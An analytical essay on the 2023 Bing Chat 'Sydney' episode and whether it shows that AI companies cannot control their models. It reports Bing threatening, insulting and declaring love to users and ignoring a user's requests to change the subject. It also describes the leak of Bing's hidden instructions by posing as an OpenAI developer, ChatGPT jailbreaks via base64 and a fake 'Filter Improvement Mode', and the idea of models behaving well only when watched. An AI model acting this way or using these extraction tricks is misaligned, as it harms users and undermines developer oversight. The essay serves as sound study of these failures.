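# Bing's "Sydney" as evidence that AI companies cannot control their models

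## What Bing Chat did in February 2023

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. It ran on a language model from OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT ten weeks earlier. Its codename inside Microsoft was Sydney. Within days, some testers were posting conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or declared its love, and "Sydney" soon came to mean the character in those conversations as well as the product. Microsoft restricted the chatbot on 17 February.

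Writers still disagree about what the episode showed. Some argue that AI companies cannot control their models, meaning that they cannot make them behave reliably as intended. Others reply that users led a text-predicting program into a role and that it played the role. Much of the disagreement is about whether users provoked the chatbot's replies, so it matters what each user had typed before the widely quoted lines.

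### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A chatbot of this kind starts as a base model, which a company trains only to continue text. Training uses enormous amounts of writing, much of it from the internet, to adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions of the next word are close to the real one. A base model has no settled character and can continue a recipe or a hostile online argument equally well. If someone types a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both patterns are common in its training text.

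Fine-tuning, which is further training of the base model, narrows the range of text the model is likely to produce. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to the same request, people rate them, and further training makes the kinds of answer they liked more probable and other kinds less so. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, so that people don't have to read every answer. Both methods change how probable different answers are without installing a rule that the model cannot break, and an unusual conversation can still draw out a kind of text that no rater ever saw.

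Besides training the model, the company places written instructions in front of every conversation, where the user cannot see them. These do not bind the model like rules either. McGregor (2023) explains in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* that the instructions are more text for the model to continue, and whatever the user types later can outweigh them. McGregor told ChatGPT never to use the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. When McGregor then typed the opening of the old musical joke that ends on those words, ChatGPT completed it with the forbidden phrase.

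Microsoft gave Bing Chat live web search so that a model whose knowledge stopped in 2021 could give current answers. The chatbot turned a user's message into search queries and added the results to the text that the model was continuing. As a side effect, once people began writing about Bing Chat, it could find what they had written and who they were.

### The first complaint, the launch and the leak

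The earliest known complaint predates the launch by more than two months. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney", which Microsoft was then testing in India, was misbehaving. In the exchange Gupta posted, the user asks to raise the misbehaviour with the chatbot's creator, and the chatbot calls the user "either desperate or delusional". When the user threatens to report it, it answers, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune (2023), revisiting the post after the February scandal, wrote of "apparent misbehavior", and that caution seems right. The evidence is a forum post, and the part that news articles reprinted begins with the user already complaining, so it doesn't show what started the quarrel. If the exchange is genuine, though, Microsoft had a report of this behaviour on its own website before the launch.

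Bing Chat launched as a limited preview on desktop computers. Microsoft (2023) invited the public to try sample queries and join a waitlist, and planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks.

The hidden instructions leaked the next day. Willison, a web developer who blogged about the affair, credits the first leak to Kevin Liu, a Stanford student. On 9 February Marvin von Hagen got much the same document by posing as an OpenAI developer and asking for it. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* describes him as a 23-year-old German student testing the chatbot's limits. Under the instructions, which Willison reprinted in *Bing* (2023), Sydney was to identify itself as "Bing Search", keep its codename secret, and give answers that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". If a user asked for its rules, it was to decline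 because they were "confidential and permanent". A model can invent a document like this, but several people extracted nearly the same text by different tricks, and on 14 February Microsoft's director of communications confirmed to The Verge that it was genuine. Explanations of why the training had not produced a better-behaved chatbot were still guesswork. Willison guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on the instructions.

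### The conversations

On 12 February a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. The user asked for the date, Bing gave it correctly, and the user pointed out that December 2022 was therefore in the past. Bing then reversed itself and insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and accused the user of wasting its time. In the conversation as Willison reprints it, the user's messages are short corrections, a question about why Bing sounded aggressive, and offers to help. Bing ended by demanding an apology and telling the user, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good Bing."

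This is the hardest of the February conversations to blame on provocation, because the user was right and stayed polite. The evidence is screenshots, which anyone can fake. Willison considered that possibility and thought it unlikely, partly because the account had an ordinary posting history and the tone matched many other reports.

Better evidence arrived two days later. Another Reddit user had described how Bing turned hostile when given an article from the technology site Ars Technica about the leaked instructions. Ars Technica tried it, got the same hostility, and published the result on 14 February (Willison, 2024, *Notes from Bing Chat*). A reporter at Tom's Hardware had a similar experience. Bing called Ars Technica unreliable, citing a media-rating organisation whose page rates the site as reliable. It then rejected ZDNet for having covered the same story. So the hostility was not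 a hoax, and users could provoke it without asking for it, by showing the chatbot a true report about its own leaked instructions.

Von Hagen's case had the same trigger, but he also raised the subject of harm himself. On 14 February he gave his name and asked what Bing knew about him and what it honestly thought of him. In the same message he asked whether protecting its rules from being changed by him or not harming him was more important. Bing searched the web for his name, found his posts about the leak, called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." It added that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

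Reports often quoted that line without the question. Von Hagen had set up the choice between rules and harm himself, and Bing picked the answer that no developer would want. Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user* recounts a second exchange, which opened with only an introduction and a request for an honest opinion. Bing again called him a threat, this time to its "security and privacy", so the leading question may explain the remark about harm but does not explain the hostility.

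Bing Chat was also hostile to Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, who had written about the faults of AI search engines. NPR (2023) reported that the chatbot compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

The longest and best-documented conversation took place on the evening of 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours with Bing Chat. The newspaper printed the full transcript. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) admits that he "pushed Bing's A.I. out of its comfort zone", and the transcript confirms this.

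Roose's first fourteen messages are mild. For instance, he asks whether Bing would like to change any of its rules, and it says no. In the fifteenth, he brings up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that people repress, and asks what Bing's is like. Bing answers that it does not know whether it has one. Roose suggests some things such a self might wish for, including a change of rules, and asks Bing to be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing first warns that "this is not the real me". Then, in a passage that was quoted around the world, it says that if it does have a shadow self, it is tired of its rules and of the Bing team and wants to be free, powerful and alive.

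Roose praised this and asked for examples of destructive acts. Bing began a list, which vanished from the screen, apparently because a safety filter had caught it. He asked again, calling the question purely hypothetical, and got a list that included spreading malware and manipulating users into dangerous acts. He asked for something more extreme, and the answer vanished again. Bing then asked to change the subject. Roose urged it "as a friend" to keep going, and it called him pushy and manipulative.

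So Roose had asked for the dark wishes, in some cases more than once. It is less clear whether he prompted the declaration of love, which he wrote came "out of nowhere". Shortly before it, he had told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it. Bing offered him a question, a secret or a hug, and he asked for a secret, "something you've never told anyone". Bing replied that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose had invited a confession, but nothing he had typed was about romance.

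Roose certainly did not invite the declarations of love that came over the next hour. He tried four times to change the subject, and each time Bing returned to love, even after a question about programming languages. When he wrote that he was happily married, Bing told him that he and his spouse did not love each other. When he asked for help buying a rake, Bing did give him ordinary search results. It resumed the love talk only after Roose turned down an offer to change the subject and said he had the feeling Bing wanted to change it. The product was ignoring plain requests from its user, which is a different failing from saying alarming things on demand, even if one can explain it as a text predictor continuing text that was by then mostly about love.

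The record of Bing's threat to Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, is much thinner. On 16 February Lazar posted a screen recording in which Bing writes that it can blackmail, hack, expose and ruin its user, and then deletes the message. My Modern Met also reported blackmail threats that a user had recorded before Bing removed them. A recording is good evidence that the words appeared, but the threat became famous as a quotation, without the messages that led up to it, so it is little help in judging who provoked whom. Nathan Edwards, an editor at The Verge, was open about his part in provoking Bing. He began his post of a "confession", in which Bing claimed to have murdered one of its developers, with "I pushed again."

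### Microsoft's response

Microsoft's first explanation was the length of the conversations. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose on 15 February that he did not know why Bing had professed love, but that the length and range of the chat might have contributed. He said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft published a review, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, the same day, according to MSPoweruser. The company reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could "be prompted/provoked" into a tone that its designers had not intended. It attributed this to long sessions confusing the model about which question it was answering, and to the model's tendency to mirror the user's tone. It added that most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

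That fits Roose's conversation, in which the shadow-self question was his fifteenth message. It fits von Hagen's badly. The leaked instructions told Bing to introduce itself only at the start of a conversation, and the reply in which Bing ranked its rules above his safety opens with "Hello, this is Bing", so it was probably the first reply of the session. The user in the *Avatar* quarrel also didn't set a hostile tone for Bing to mirror.

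On Friday 17 February Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* introduced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Willison suggested that this might work because, in a long chat, the hidden instructions may scroll out of the text that the model can take in at once. Around the same time Bing began to answer questions about itself or its feelings with a stock sentence declining to continue. This stock reply probably mattered more than the cap for cases like von Hagen's, which needed only one turn.

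Neither Microsoft nor anyone else ever published how often the chatbot became hostile to users. Microsoft's review reported that 71% of ratings on the AI's answers were a "thumbs up", but that figure doesn't measure threats. Its announcement of the caps reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, which measures only length. The nearest thing to a count is the phrase "a handful of cases" in Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. The examples in circulation can't show how common the behavior was, because people chose them for being striking, including those in the best-known collection, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. They establish that Bing Chat could behave this way with different users, sometimes after very little prompting, but nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether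 it did so in one conversation in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the caps. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported an increase to 6 turns per session and 60 per day on the following Tuesday. According to Digital Trends (2023), Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February, then allowed 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported that the limits rose to 20 per session and 200 per day in mid-March, and to 30 and 300 on 1 June, six times the original caps.

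## The argument about control and the replies to it, December 2022 to March 2023

### Alexander's essay on ChatGPT

The argument that many people now associate with Sydney is older than Bing Chat. In December 2022 Scott Alexander published an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten arguing that the leading AI companies could not control their own systems and that this ought to worry people. The essay is about ChatGPT, which had just been released. OpenAI had used RLHF extensively to stop ChatGPT from saying offensive or dangerous things, but users quickly found ways around it. ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the request came in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. In a "Filter Improvement Mode" that OpenAI had never programmed, it would also explain how to cook methamphetamine.

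Alexander argued that even if readers did not care about hotwiring, OpenAI did, and it had tried the best techniques it knew and still failed. People working on the problem had admitted to Alexander that they had no better technique for more powerful future systems.

The simplest of the essay's three complaints about RLHF is that it works poorly. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood had to find and penalise 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts could still make the model describe violence. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again, but that it would never reach zero.

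If that guess is right and every halving takes the same number of corrected examples, ten halvings take 60,000 examples and leave about one in 1,000 of the original failures. A chatbot that began by failing in one conversation in 100 would then fail in about one in 100,000. That is very good for a search engine, though a service with a million conversations a day would still produce about ten failures daily. The assumption that every halving takes the same effort is also optimistic, because failures become harder to find as they become rarer. Before the tenth halving, the model fails 1/512 as often as it did originally, so testers who sample its outputs at random must read 512 times as many to collect their 6,000 examples. Alexander suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public partly to have users do this searching for free.

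Alexander next complained that RLHF can trade one fault for another. The people who rate answers presumably want them to be helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims conflict. If raters punish unhelpful answers, the model learns to make things up when it lacks the information. Punishing offensive answers teaches it to avoid awkward truths. For example, when asked whether men are taller than women on average, ChatGPT gave a false but inoffensive answer.

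The last complaint concerns models that did not yet exist. RLHF can correct only the behaviour a model shows during training. A model clever enough to understand its situation could behave well while people were watching and differently afterwards. Alexander thought ChatGPT was much too dumb to do this.

The essay also predicts that OpenAI will "probably solve its immediate PR problem" by training away the failures that users had found, until only an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break its chatbot. The same strategy might work for GPT-4 and later products, but it would fail once a single error could be disastrous, or once an AI had learned to hide its bad behaviour. The argument is hard to test on chatbots because it predicts both that they will misbehave and that patching will then mostly work. A scandal is therefore only weak evidence for the part about future systems, and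 a successful repair is hardly evidence against it.

### From ChatGPT to Bing Chat

Hubinger's post of 15 February 2023 brought the Bing conversations to the attention of people who already worried about AI risk. He called the chatbot "blatantly, aggressively misaligned" in the title, and some readers thought he meant that the chatbot wanted to hurt people. Hubinger explained in the comments that he had included the examples because the model was misaligned relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. By that standard, a threat to a user counts as misalignment regardless of what process inside the model produced it.

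The post is short and draws a limited conclusion. Hubinger was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed, since many of the failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's. The post offers a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat might run on a larger base model than ChatGPT, and that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models. In the comments, Hubinger agreed that many other explanations were plausible and that it was hard to choose among them without knowing how the companies had trained the model. Careless fine-tuning would also explain the conversations, and would be much less worrying.

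The mainstream press also drew conclusions about the future. TIME introduced its article on the threats as "a sign of worse to come".

Alexander connected the December argument to Bing on 1 March, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay about OpenAI's statement of its long-term plans. He wrote that recent AIs had tried "lying to, blackmailing, threatening, and seducing users", that AI companies freely admit they can't really control their AIs, and that solving this before superintelligence arrives looked like a high priority. Later in the essay, he added that Bing's chatbot had tried to blackmail users and "everyone laughed that off".

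In the essay, Alexander also guessed that OpenAI had given Microsoft a rough draft of GPT-4, and that Microsoft had released it without fine-tuning and other steps that OpenAI would not have skipped. Alexander called this "total guesswork". But if it were true, Microsoft would not have used the available means of control, and Bing would be a poor match for the December essay, which was about a company that had used them and found them inadequate.

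So "AI companies cannot control their models" can mean at least three things when someone says it about Sydney:

- Microsoft and OpenAI did not control this model.
- They could not have controlled it, even with careful use of the best methods of the time.
- Companies will not be able to control much more capable models.

Microsoft more or less conceded that it did not control this model when it wrote of a tone its designers had not intended. Showing that Microsoft could not have controlled it would require evidence that the company had seriously tried the known methods, and in March 2023 the public had none. The claim about stronger models rests mostly on Alexander's point about AIs that behave well only when observed. Bing Chat is an odd example of that, because it did not hide its behaviour from people who might report it. It insulted an Associated Press reporter and declared its love to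 a New York Times columnist.

Most of the dismissals that appeared in February and March tell against one of these claims and leave the others alone.

### Autocomplete, mirrors and the press

In *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*, published in The Verge on 17 February, James Vincent compared chatbot users to animals that mistake their own reflection for another animal. Vincent called chatbots "autocomplete tools" trained on human writing, including stories about superintelligent machines, and argued that when a chatbot talks like such a machine, people are seeing those stories reflected. The article criticised Roose and the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had both denied that Sydney was sentient and then described their evenings with it as if they had met somebody.

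Vincent's warning against treating Bing as a person is sound, and he had good precedents. In the 1960s users grew attached to ELIZA, a program that could do little more than repeat stock phrases. But his article is about sentience, and none of the three claims about control depends on Bing being sentient. A program can produce threats that its maker did not want without feeling anything. Vincent also calls chatbots unreliable sources that make things up and echo whatever users believe, which is close to saying that their makers cannot get them to behave as intended.

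The idea of an echo also explains some of the conversations better than others. It fits Roose's, in which he asked for dark wishes and got them. It fits the *Avatar* quarrel less well, because the user correctly said that the year was 2023 and an echo would have agreed. As evidence for the echo idea, Vincent cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that larger language models are more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back. That finding counts slightly against dismissing the worry about stronger models, because it suggests that an unwanted habit can get stronger as models grow.

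Mike Solana's essay of 20 February for the online magazine Pirate Wires is angrier, and its main target is the press. Solana complained that most of the popular screenshots were cropped or impossible to corroborate. Roose's transcript was authentic, but Solana thought its framing was dishonest because Roose never told readers how a language model works or that he had been prompting it for frightening material. Solana went through the shadow-self exchange to show this, and pointed out that journalists already write AI horror stories like the one Roose finally got. Solana wrote that "Kevin is making scary faces in a mirror, and talking to himself," and concluded that "Bing worked."

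Solana is right about the shadow self, and much of the coverage did leave out the questions. Some of Solana's technical explanation is doubtful. Solana describes Bing as looking up its answers in web searches and earlier conversations, but a language model can write a story about a rogue AI without searching, because its training data included many of them.

The verdict that Bing was working as designed is harder to accept, because a filter, apparently Microsoft's own, repeatedly deleted what it had written for Roose. Solana also has trouble explaining the declarations of love, writing that Roose "somehow triggers" them, wondering whether they might be a safety feature for users who seem depressed, and a little later conceding that the chatbot "seems sort of broken". A search assistant that keeps telling its user to leave his wife after he has asked it to stop is not doing what Microsoft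 built it to do. Solana disagrees less with people who worry about AI than the essay's tone suggests, since it says that there are legitimate concerns about AI and that discussing them is important.

### Words and acts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Hubinger's post that what a model's words mean and what the model is doing are separate questions. If a model writes "I'm thinking about ways to kill you", it does not follow that any computation inside it represents the reader or is searching for ways to kill anybody. The sentence may be a hallucination, like an invented book title. Wentworth would count an output as real evidence of danger if it caused someone's death or if the model had optimised it to do so.

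Hubinger replied that the post judged Bing by what its developers presumably wanted. Wentworth accepted that Bing was misaligned in that sense, and objected only that readers would easily misinterpret so many lurid examples. They still disagreed about what Microsoft should fear most, which Hubinger thought was obviously hostility to customers and Wentworth thought was a false answer that someone acted on and could then sue over.

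So the objection does not affect the claim that Microsoft did not control its chatbot. It does count against reading the threats as a preview of an AI that pursues harmful goals, and other commenters disputed it on that point. One pointed out that nobody had a principled way to tell a hallucinated threat from a planned one. The commenter would have bet fairly heavily against any real intent behind Bing's threats, but thought it overconfident to call them no evidence at all.

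Another commenter was more worried about what developers would connect such models to. In SayCan, a robotics system, a language model writes the steps of a plan and a separate program turns them into movements. If such a model writes "kill this person", it matters little whether it was playing a part. Bing Chat could only search the web and write replies, which is the main reason its threats came to nothing. The commenter admitted that a harmful plan written in plain language is easy to catch, since a second model can read it before the robot acts. But this check would roughly double the computation needed and might become unreliable with more capable models.

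### Provocation, and the comparison with ChatGPT

Microsoft's defence was that users had provoked the chatbot. In CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, broadcast in March, the company's president, Brad Smith, said that the chatbot "jumped the guardrails" after someone had prompted it for two hours with a kind of conversation that Microsoft had not anticipated. Smith said engineers fixed the problem in 24 hours, partly by limiting the length of conversations.

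Roose's whole conversation lasted two hours, and the declarations of love began about halfway through. The *Avatar* quarrel took only a few polite messages to start. The 24 hours seem to run from the publication of Roose's column on 16 February to the caps of 17 February, but Kevin Scott had already discussed the conversation with Roose on the 15th. The caps are also a limited fix. They make the model behave strangely less often by preventing long conversations, but they don't change the model itself.

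A commenter on Hubinger's post made a better version of Smith's defence, finding most of the alarming chatbot transcripts "extraordinarily cheesy" because a person has worked hard to extract them. On this view, blaming the developer demands a resistance to misuse that we expect of no other tool. The commenter was a little more concerned about Bing, which seemed to misbehave by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view of Roose in *AI #1*, a roundup of the affair. Mowshowitz compared Roose's methods to those of a reporter flattering a reluctant source, and thought the shadow-self answer was a good response to the question, but was still alarmed by the episode.

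The usual reply was that the same provocation did not have this effect on ChatGPT. A commenter who had spent time with several chatbots wrote that users were provoking Bing into hostility, not programming it to be hostile, and that no such prompt would get a similar response from ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The commenter added that users more or less had to ask those chatbots to play an evil character to make them malicious. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also contrasted Bing with ChatGPT when he spoke to the Associated Press, and called it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed guardrails OpenAI had managed to build.

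The comparison between the two chatbots is probably right, although nobody seems to have published a systematic test that sent both the same messages. Some of the conversations could not have been repeated exactly with ChatGPT, because it could not search the web then and so could not have found von Hagen's posts about the leak. But millions of people had been trying to embarrass ChatGPT since November, and threats against its users were not among the well-known results.

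If it is right, provocation does not fully excuse Bing Chat's behavior. It also weakens the claim that the companies could not have controlled Bing Chat, because OpenAI had already released a chatbot that rarely threatened anyone. One commenter took comfort that Sydney might then not be evidence of RLHF failing in larger models. Another agreed but replied that the tricks users played on ChatGPT had already shown the problems with RLHF. The second commenter seems right. ChatGPT is the better example for anyone who thinks the methods of the time were inadequate, because OpenAI had trained it with care, and it was Alexander's original example.

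### Buggy software, or a thing nobody understood

80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* is a dismissal by Benjamin Hilton, who took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. He wrote for the organisation, which advises people on careers, and disclosed that his brother had worked for OpenAI. Hilton agreed that Bing had done things its designers did not want, but denied that this was a "misalignment failure". His disagreement with Hubinger is largely about the meaning of "misalignment", which Hilton reserved for systems that have a coherent goal their designers do not want and make plans to reach it.

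Hilton cared about goals because an AI that seeks power could cause a catastrophe. On this argument, a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire power, since both help it reach the goal. Hilton thought it unlikely that Bing had such goals, and thought poor training explained its behaviour better. Microsoft might have used too little feedback, bad feedback, or a worse version of RLHF. Hilton compared the result to *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a video game notorious for its bugs when it was released in 2014. Hilton added in a footnote that it is unclear what "having goals" means, which is a reason to doubt the argument about power as well as to be unsure about Bing.

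This is a good argument against using Sydney as evidence about power-seeking AI. Hilton was also fairly relaxed about how companies would treat more dangerous systems, arguing that they have more reason to be careful when more is at stake. This holds only if they recognise the danger before release. Hilton acknowledged that someone might build a dangerous system without realising it, and took one serious lesson from Bing, which was that companies racing each other may release systems before they are ready.

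The comparison with buggy software is also limited, because a programmer can usually trace a bug in a game to particular lines of code. Microsoft's chief technology officer could not tell Roose why the chatbot had professed love for him, and outsiders could only guess. Holden Karnofsky's answer in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, summed up there as "yes and no", centred on this point.

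The "no" is close to Hilton's view. Karnofsky, who had written at length about AI risk but had no access to Bing Chat, thought it was probably "acting out a kind of story it's seen before" and had not developed goals. He thought Microsoft had perhaps used less of the training that makes chatbots polite, which might be easy to fix, and that the chatbot posed no risk of global catastrophe. The "yes" is about how companies make these systems. They find out only after training whether a model is polite or hostile, and then have to speculate about why. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar point to CBS News, saying that researchers understand a lot about how they made these systems but are not quite sure how some of the behaviour comes about.

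Karnofsky's "yes" supports the worry about stronger models even if Bing was neither malicious nor especially hard to fix. A company that cannot explain a failure may still be able to train it away, but it will have trouble knowing whether it removed the cause or only the examples people noticed. Such ignorance does not show that stronger models cannot be controlled, and better methods of looking inside models could reduce it.

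Karnofsky expected Bing to become less weird, and warned that this "might even provide false reassurance". Mowshowitz had the same fear. The worst outcome, Mowshowitz thought, was that companies would adopt precautions good enough to prevent visible failures, convince themselves that all was well, and so lose later warnings that might have been more useful. The best was that a mostly harmless chatbot would frighten people into studying the problem while they could still switch the chatbot off.

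## What came out about how Bing Chat was trained

Whether Microsoft and OpenAI could have controlled Bing Chat depends on how they had trained the model before releasing it. If they had given it the same careful RLHF as ChatGPT, the best available method had failed on a more powerful model. If they had skipped that training, the question is why anyone released the chatbot. Microsoft never published a full account of the training, so outsiders have had to rely on a presentation, a manager's tweets and news reports citing unnamed employees.

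### Five guesses from February 2023

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who had found the missing guardrails bizarre, posted four possible explanations during the scandal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of current AI, discussed them in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. Microsoft might have released a new model, possibly GPT-4, without guardrails. It might have had a filter but found it too annoying for a search engine, or turned it off during the preview to learn what could go wrong. Or it might have expected its written instructions to be enough. Under each explanation, Microsoft had left out a safeguard that might have worked.

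Marcus added a fifth possibility, that Microsoft might have applied an older model's RLHF to the new model, where it failed. He compared this to a DeepMind system that set records on Atari games but failed at Breakout when the paddle was a few pixels higher than usual. If RLHF is that fragile, a company may have to redo it for every new model, and cannot know whether an update is safe until the public has tried it.

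Marcus describes RLHF as a separate module, which is a little misleading because a company could carry over only the human ratings or the model that predicts them. The worry still applies, though, and this is the only one of the five explanations in which somebody tried the standard method and it didn't work.

### Branwen's hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI research closely, proposed the most detailed explanation in the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Branwen thought that OpenAI and Microsoft were allies but shared as little as they could, so OpenAI had probably given Microsoft a copy of a model without the ratings, example answers and code behind ChatGPT. Microsoft was advertising a model more powerful than ChatGPT's, so Branwen guessed it was an early GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

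ChatGPT was an unexpected success, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat ten weeks after it. Branwen also thought that was too little time for anyone to rebuild OpenAI's RLHF and fit it into a search engine. Microsoft might have had six months, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described seeing the model in the summer of 2022, but Branwen considered that too short as well. Supervised fine-tuning is far easier, so Branwen thought engineers with a deadline would have used it, perhaps on conversations left over from Microsoft's older chatbots. Branwen suspected that Bing had picked up its flirting and emoji from those conversations, but had no direct evidence of what the data contained.

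The training method affects how a model handles its own mistakes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations that went well, so it gets little practice at continuing a conversation after writing something odd. Because it works by continuing text, it will most likely follow one odd reply with another. RLHF trains the model on its own answers, so its characteristic mistakes come up in training and become less likely. Branwen had noticed that ChatGPT tended to return quickly to normal after a strange answer, while Bing got steadily worse.

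A made-up example shows how fast such errors can add up. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of going wrong at each turn and never recovers once it has. It would average 0.15 bad replies in a 5-turn conversation and about 11 in a 50-turn one, more than 70 times as many. If it recovered after every mistake, the averages would be 0.05 and 0.5. On this account, Microsoft's cap of five turns worked by ending conversations before the errors could build up.

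Compounding errors are a better explanation for Roose's evening conversation with Bing than for von Hagen's exchange, where Bing was hostile almost at once. Branwen attributed cases like von Hagen's to Bing's web search. If Bing retrieves a page about its quarrel with the person who leaked its rules, that page can prompt another quarrel. Branwen expected this to get worse as more people wrote about Sydney, and soon reported that Bing was retrieving Branwen's own comments.

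### What Microsoft's staff disclosed

Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the model, described the safety work in a presentation of the new Bing. Her team had the OpenAI model play a hostile user and hold thousands of conversations with Bing. The model then labelled those conversations, following guidelines the team had adapted from the ones expert linguists use. The team used the labels to find gaps and try out fixes. Bird also said Microsoft was working with OpenAI "to improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". Branwen found no clear reference to reinforcement learning in the transcript.

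Branwen took this as strong evidence that Bing Chat had no RLHF, but it is weaker than that. Another commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that OpenAI uses "fine-tuning" for both supervised training and RLHF, so Bird's phrase could mean either. Branwen also argued that a model with RLHF would not have produced thousands of violations in testing. But Bird said her team ran thousands of *potentially* harmful conversations to see how Bing would react, and she did not say how often it failed.

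The presentation is more useful for explaining why Microsoft's tests missed Sydney. Bird's main example of harm was a request for help planning an attack on a school. A system that looks for such content can catch it, but a declaration of love contains nothing obviously forbidden. In Roose's conversation, the list of destructive acts disappeared from the screen, while the declarations of love stayed.

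Mikhail Parakhin, the manager responsible for Bing, answered users on Twitter, and Branwen collected the answers. Parakhin called the hostility "a genuine surprise", because Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with no such complaints. Deepa Gupta's forum post of November 2022, if genuine, was such a complaint. Parakhin wrote that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next message instead of answering it. If someone was arguing, it would probably continue the argument. This explanation is close to Branwen's account of compounding errors, though Parakhin attributed the confusion to a problem with the tags that mark each speaker. He also admitted that when his team set the model to attack itself, it was less creative than real users and "very nice by default".

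Parakhin's most direct remark about RLHF came on 1 March, when most users were getting a new switch between chat modes. Asked what the switch changed, he listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" along with different prompts. So Microsoft was using RLHF by then, and Branwen inferred that it probably had not been before. That may be right, but Parakhin was explaining how the modes differed from one another, not describing the February chatbot.

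The evidence is against one part of Branwen's hypothesis, which was that the model had largely invented the leaked instructions, based on text from its fine-tuning. Microsoft had confirmed that they were genuine, and a commenter who repeatedly extracted them noticed that they changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which is hard to explain if the model was reproducing memorized text. The leaked instructions may still have been incomplete, since Parakhin said that the real prompt also contained example exchanges.

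### The confirmation and OpenAI's warning

After an anonymous tip that the model was not GPT-4, Branwen came to think for a while that an improved GPT-3 was more likely. In March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of it. Alexander's "total guesswork" that the model was a rough draft of GPT-4 was therefore correct. He had also guessed that Microsoft released the draft without fine-tuning, which was at least too strong, since Bird had described some fine-tuning.

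In a note added to the original comment, Branwen announced that "a non-RLHFed GPT-4" had now been confirmed. But Microsoft's announcement confirmed only which model it used and did not mention whether the early version had gone through RLHF. Elsewhere in the comment, Branwen more cautiously suggests that OpenAI handed over a snapshot from partway through training, which then got "little or no RLHF".

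Better evidence came in June, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's team had pointed out the risks of launching a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, and warned that reducing "inaccurate or bizarre responses" would take time. Microsoft went ahead with the launch. The Journal also described rivalry between the partners, with Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Business Today (2023), covering the story, added that Bing needed several months of extensive work before users could have long conversations with it without unexpected outbursts.

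The Journal did not name its sources, and "more training" might not have meant RLHF. But OpenAI had just used RLHF to make ChatGPT presentable, and RLHF tends to reduce bizarre answers, so it was probably the missing step.

This makes Marcus's explanation less likely, because people who had watched RLHF fail on the new model were unlikely to recommend more time and training without mentioning it. A related explanation is harder to rule out. Branwen noted that supervised training on a model that has already had RLHF might mostly undo the RLHF, so Microsoft could have unknowingly spoiled a fairly well-behaved model from OpenAI. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

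### The test in India

Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, to review powerful models before their release, and that GPT-4 had gone through this review. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft followed the procedure in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

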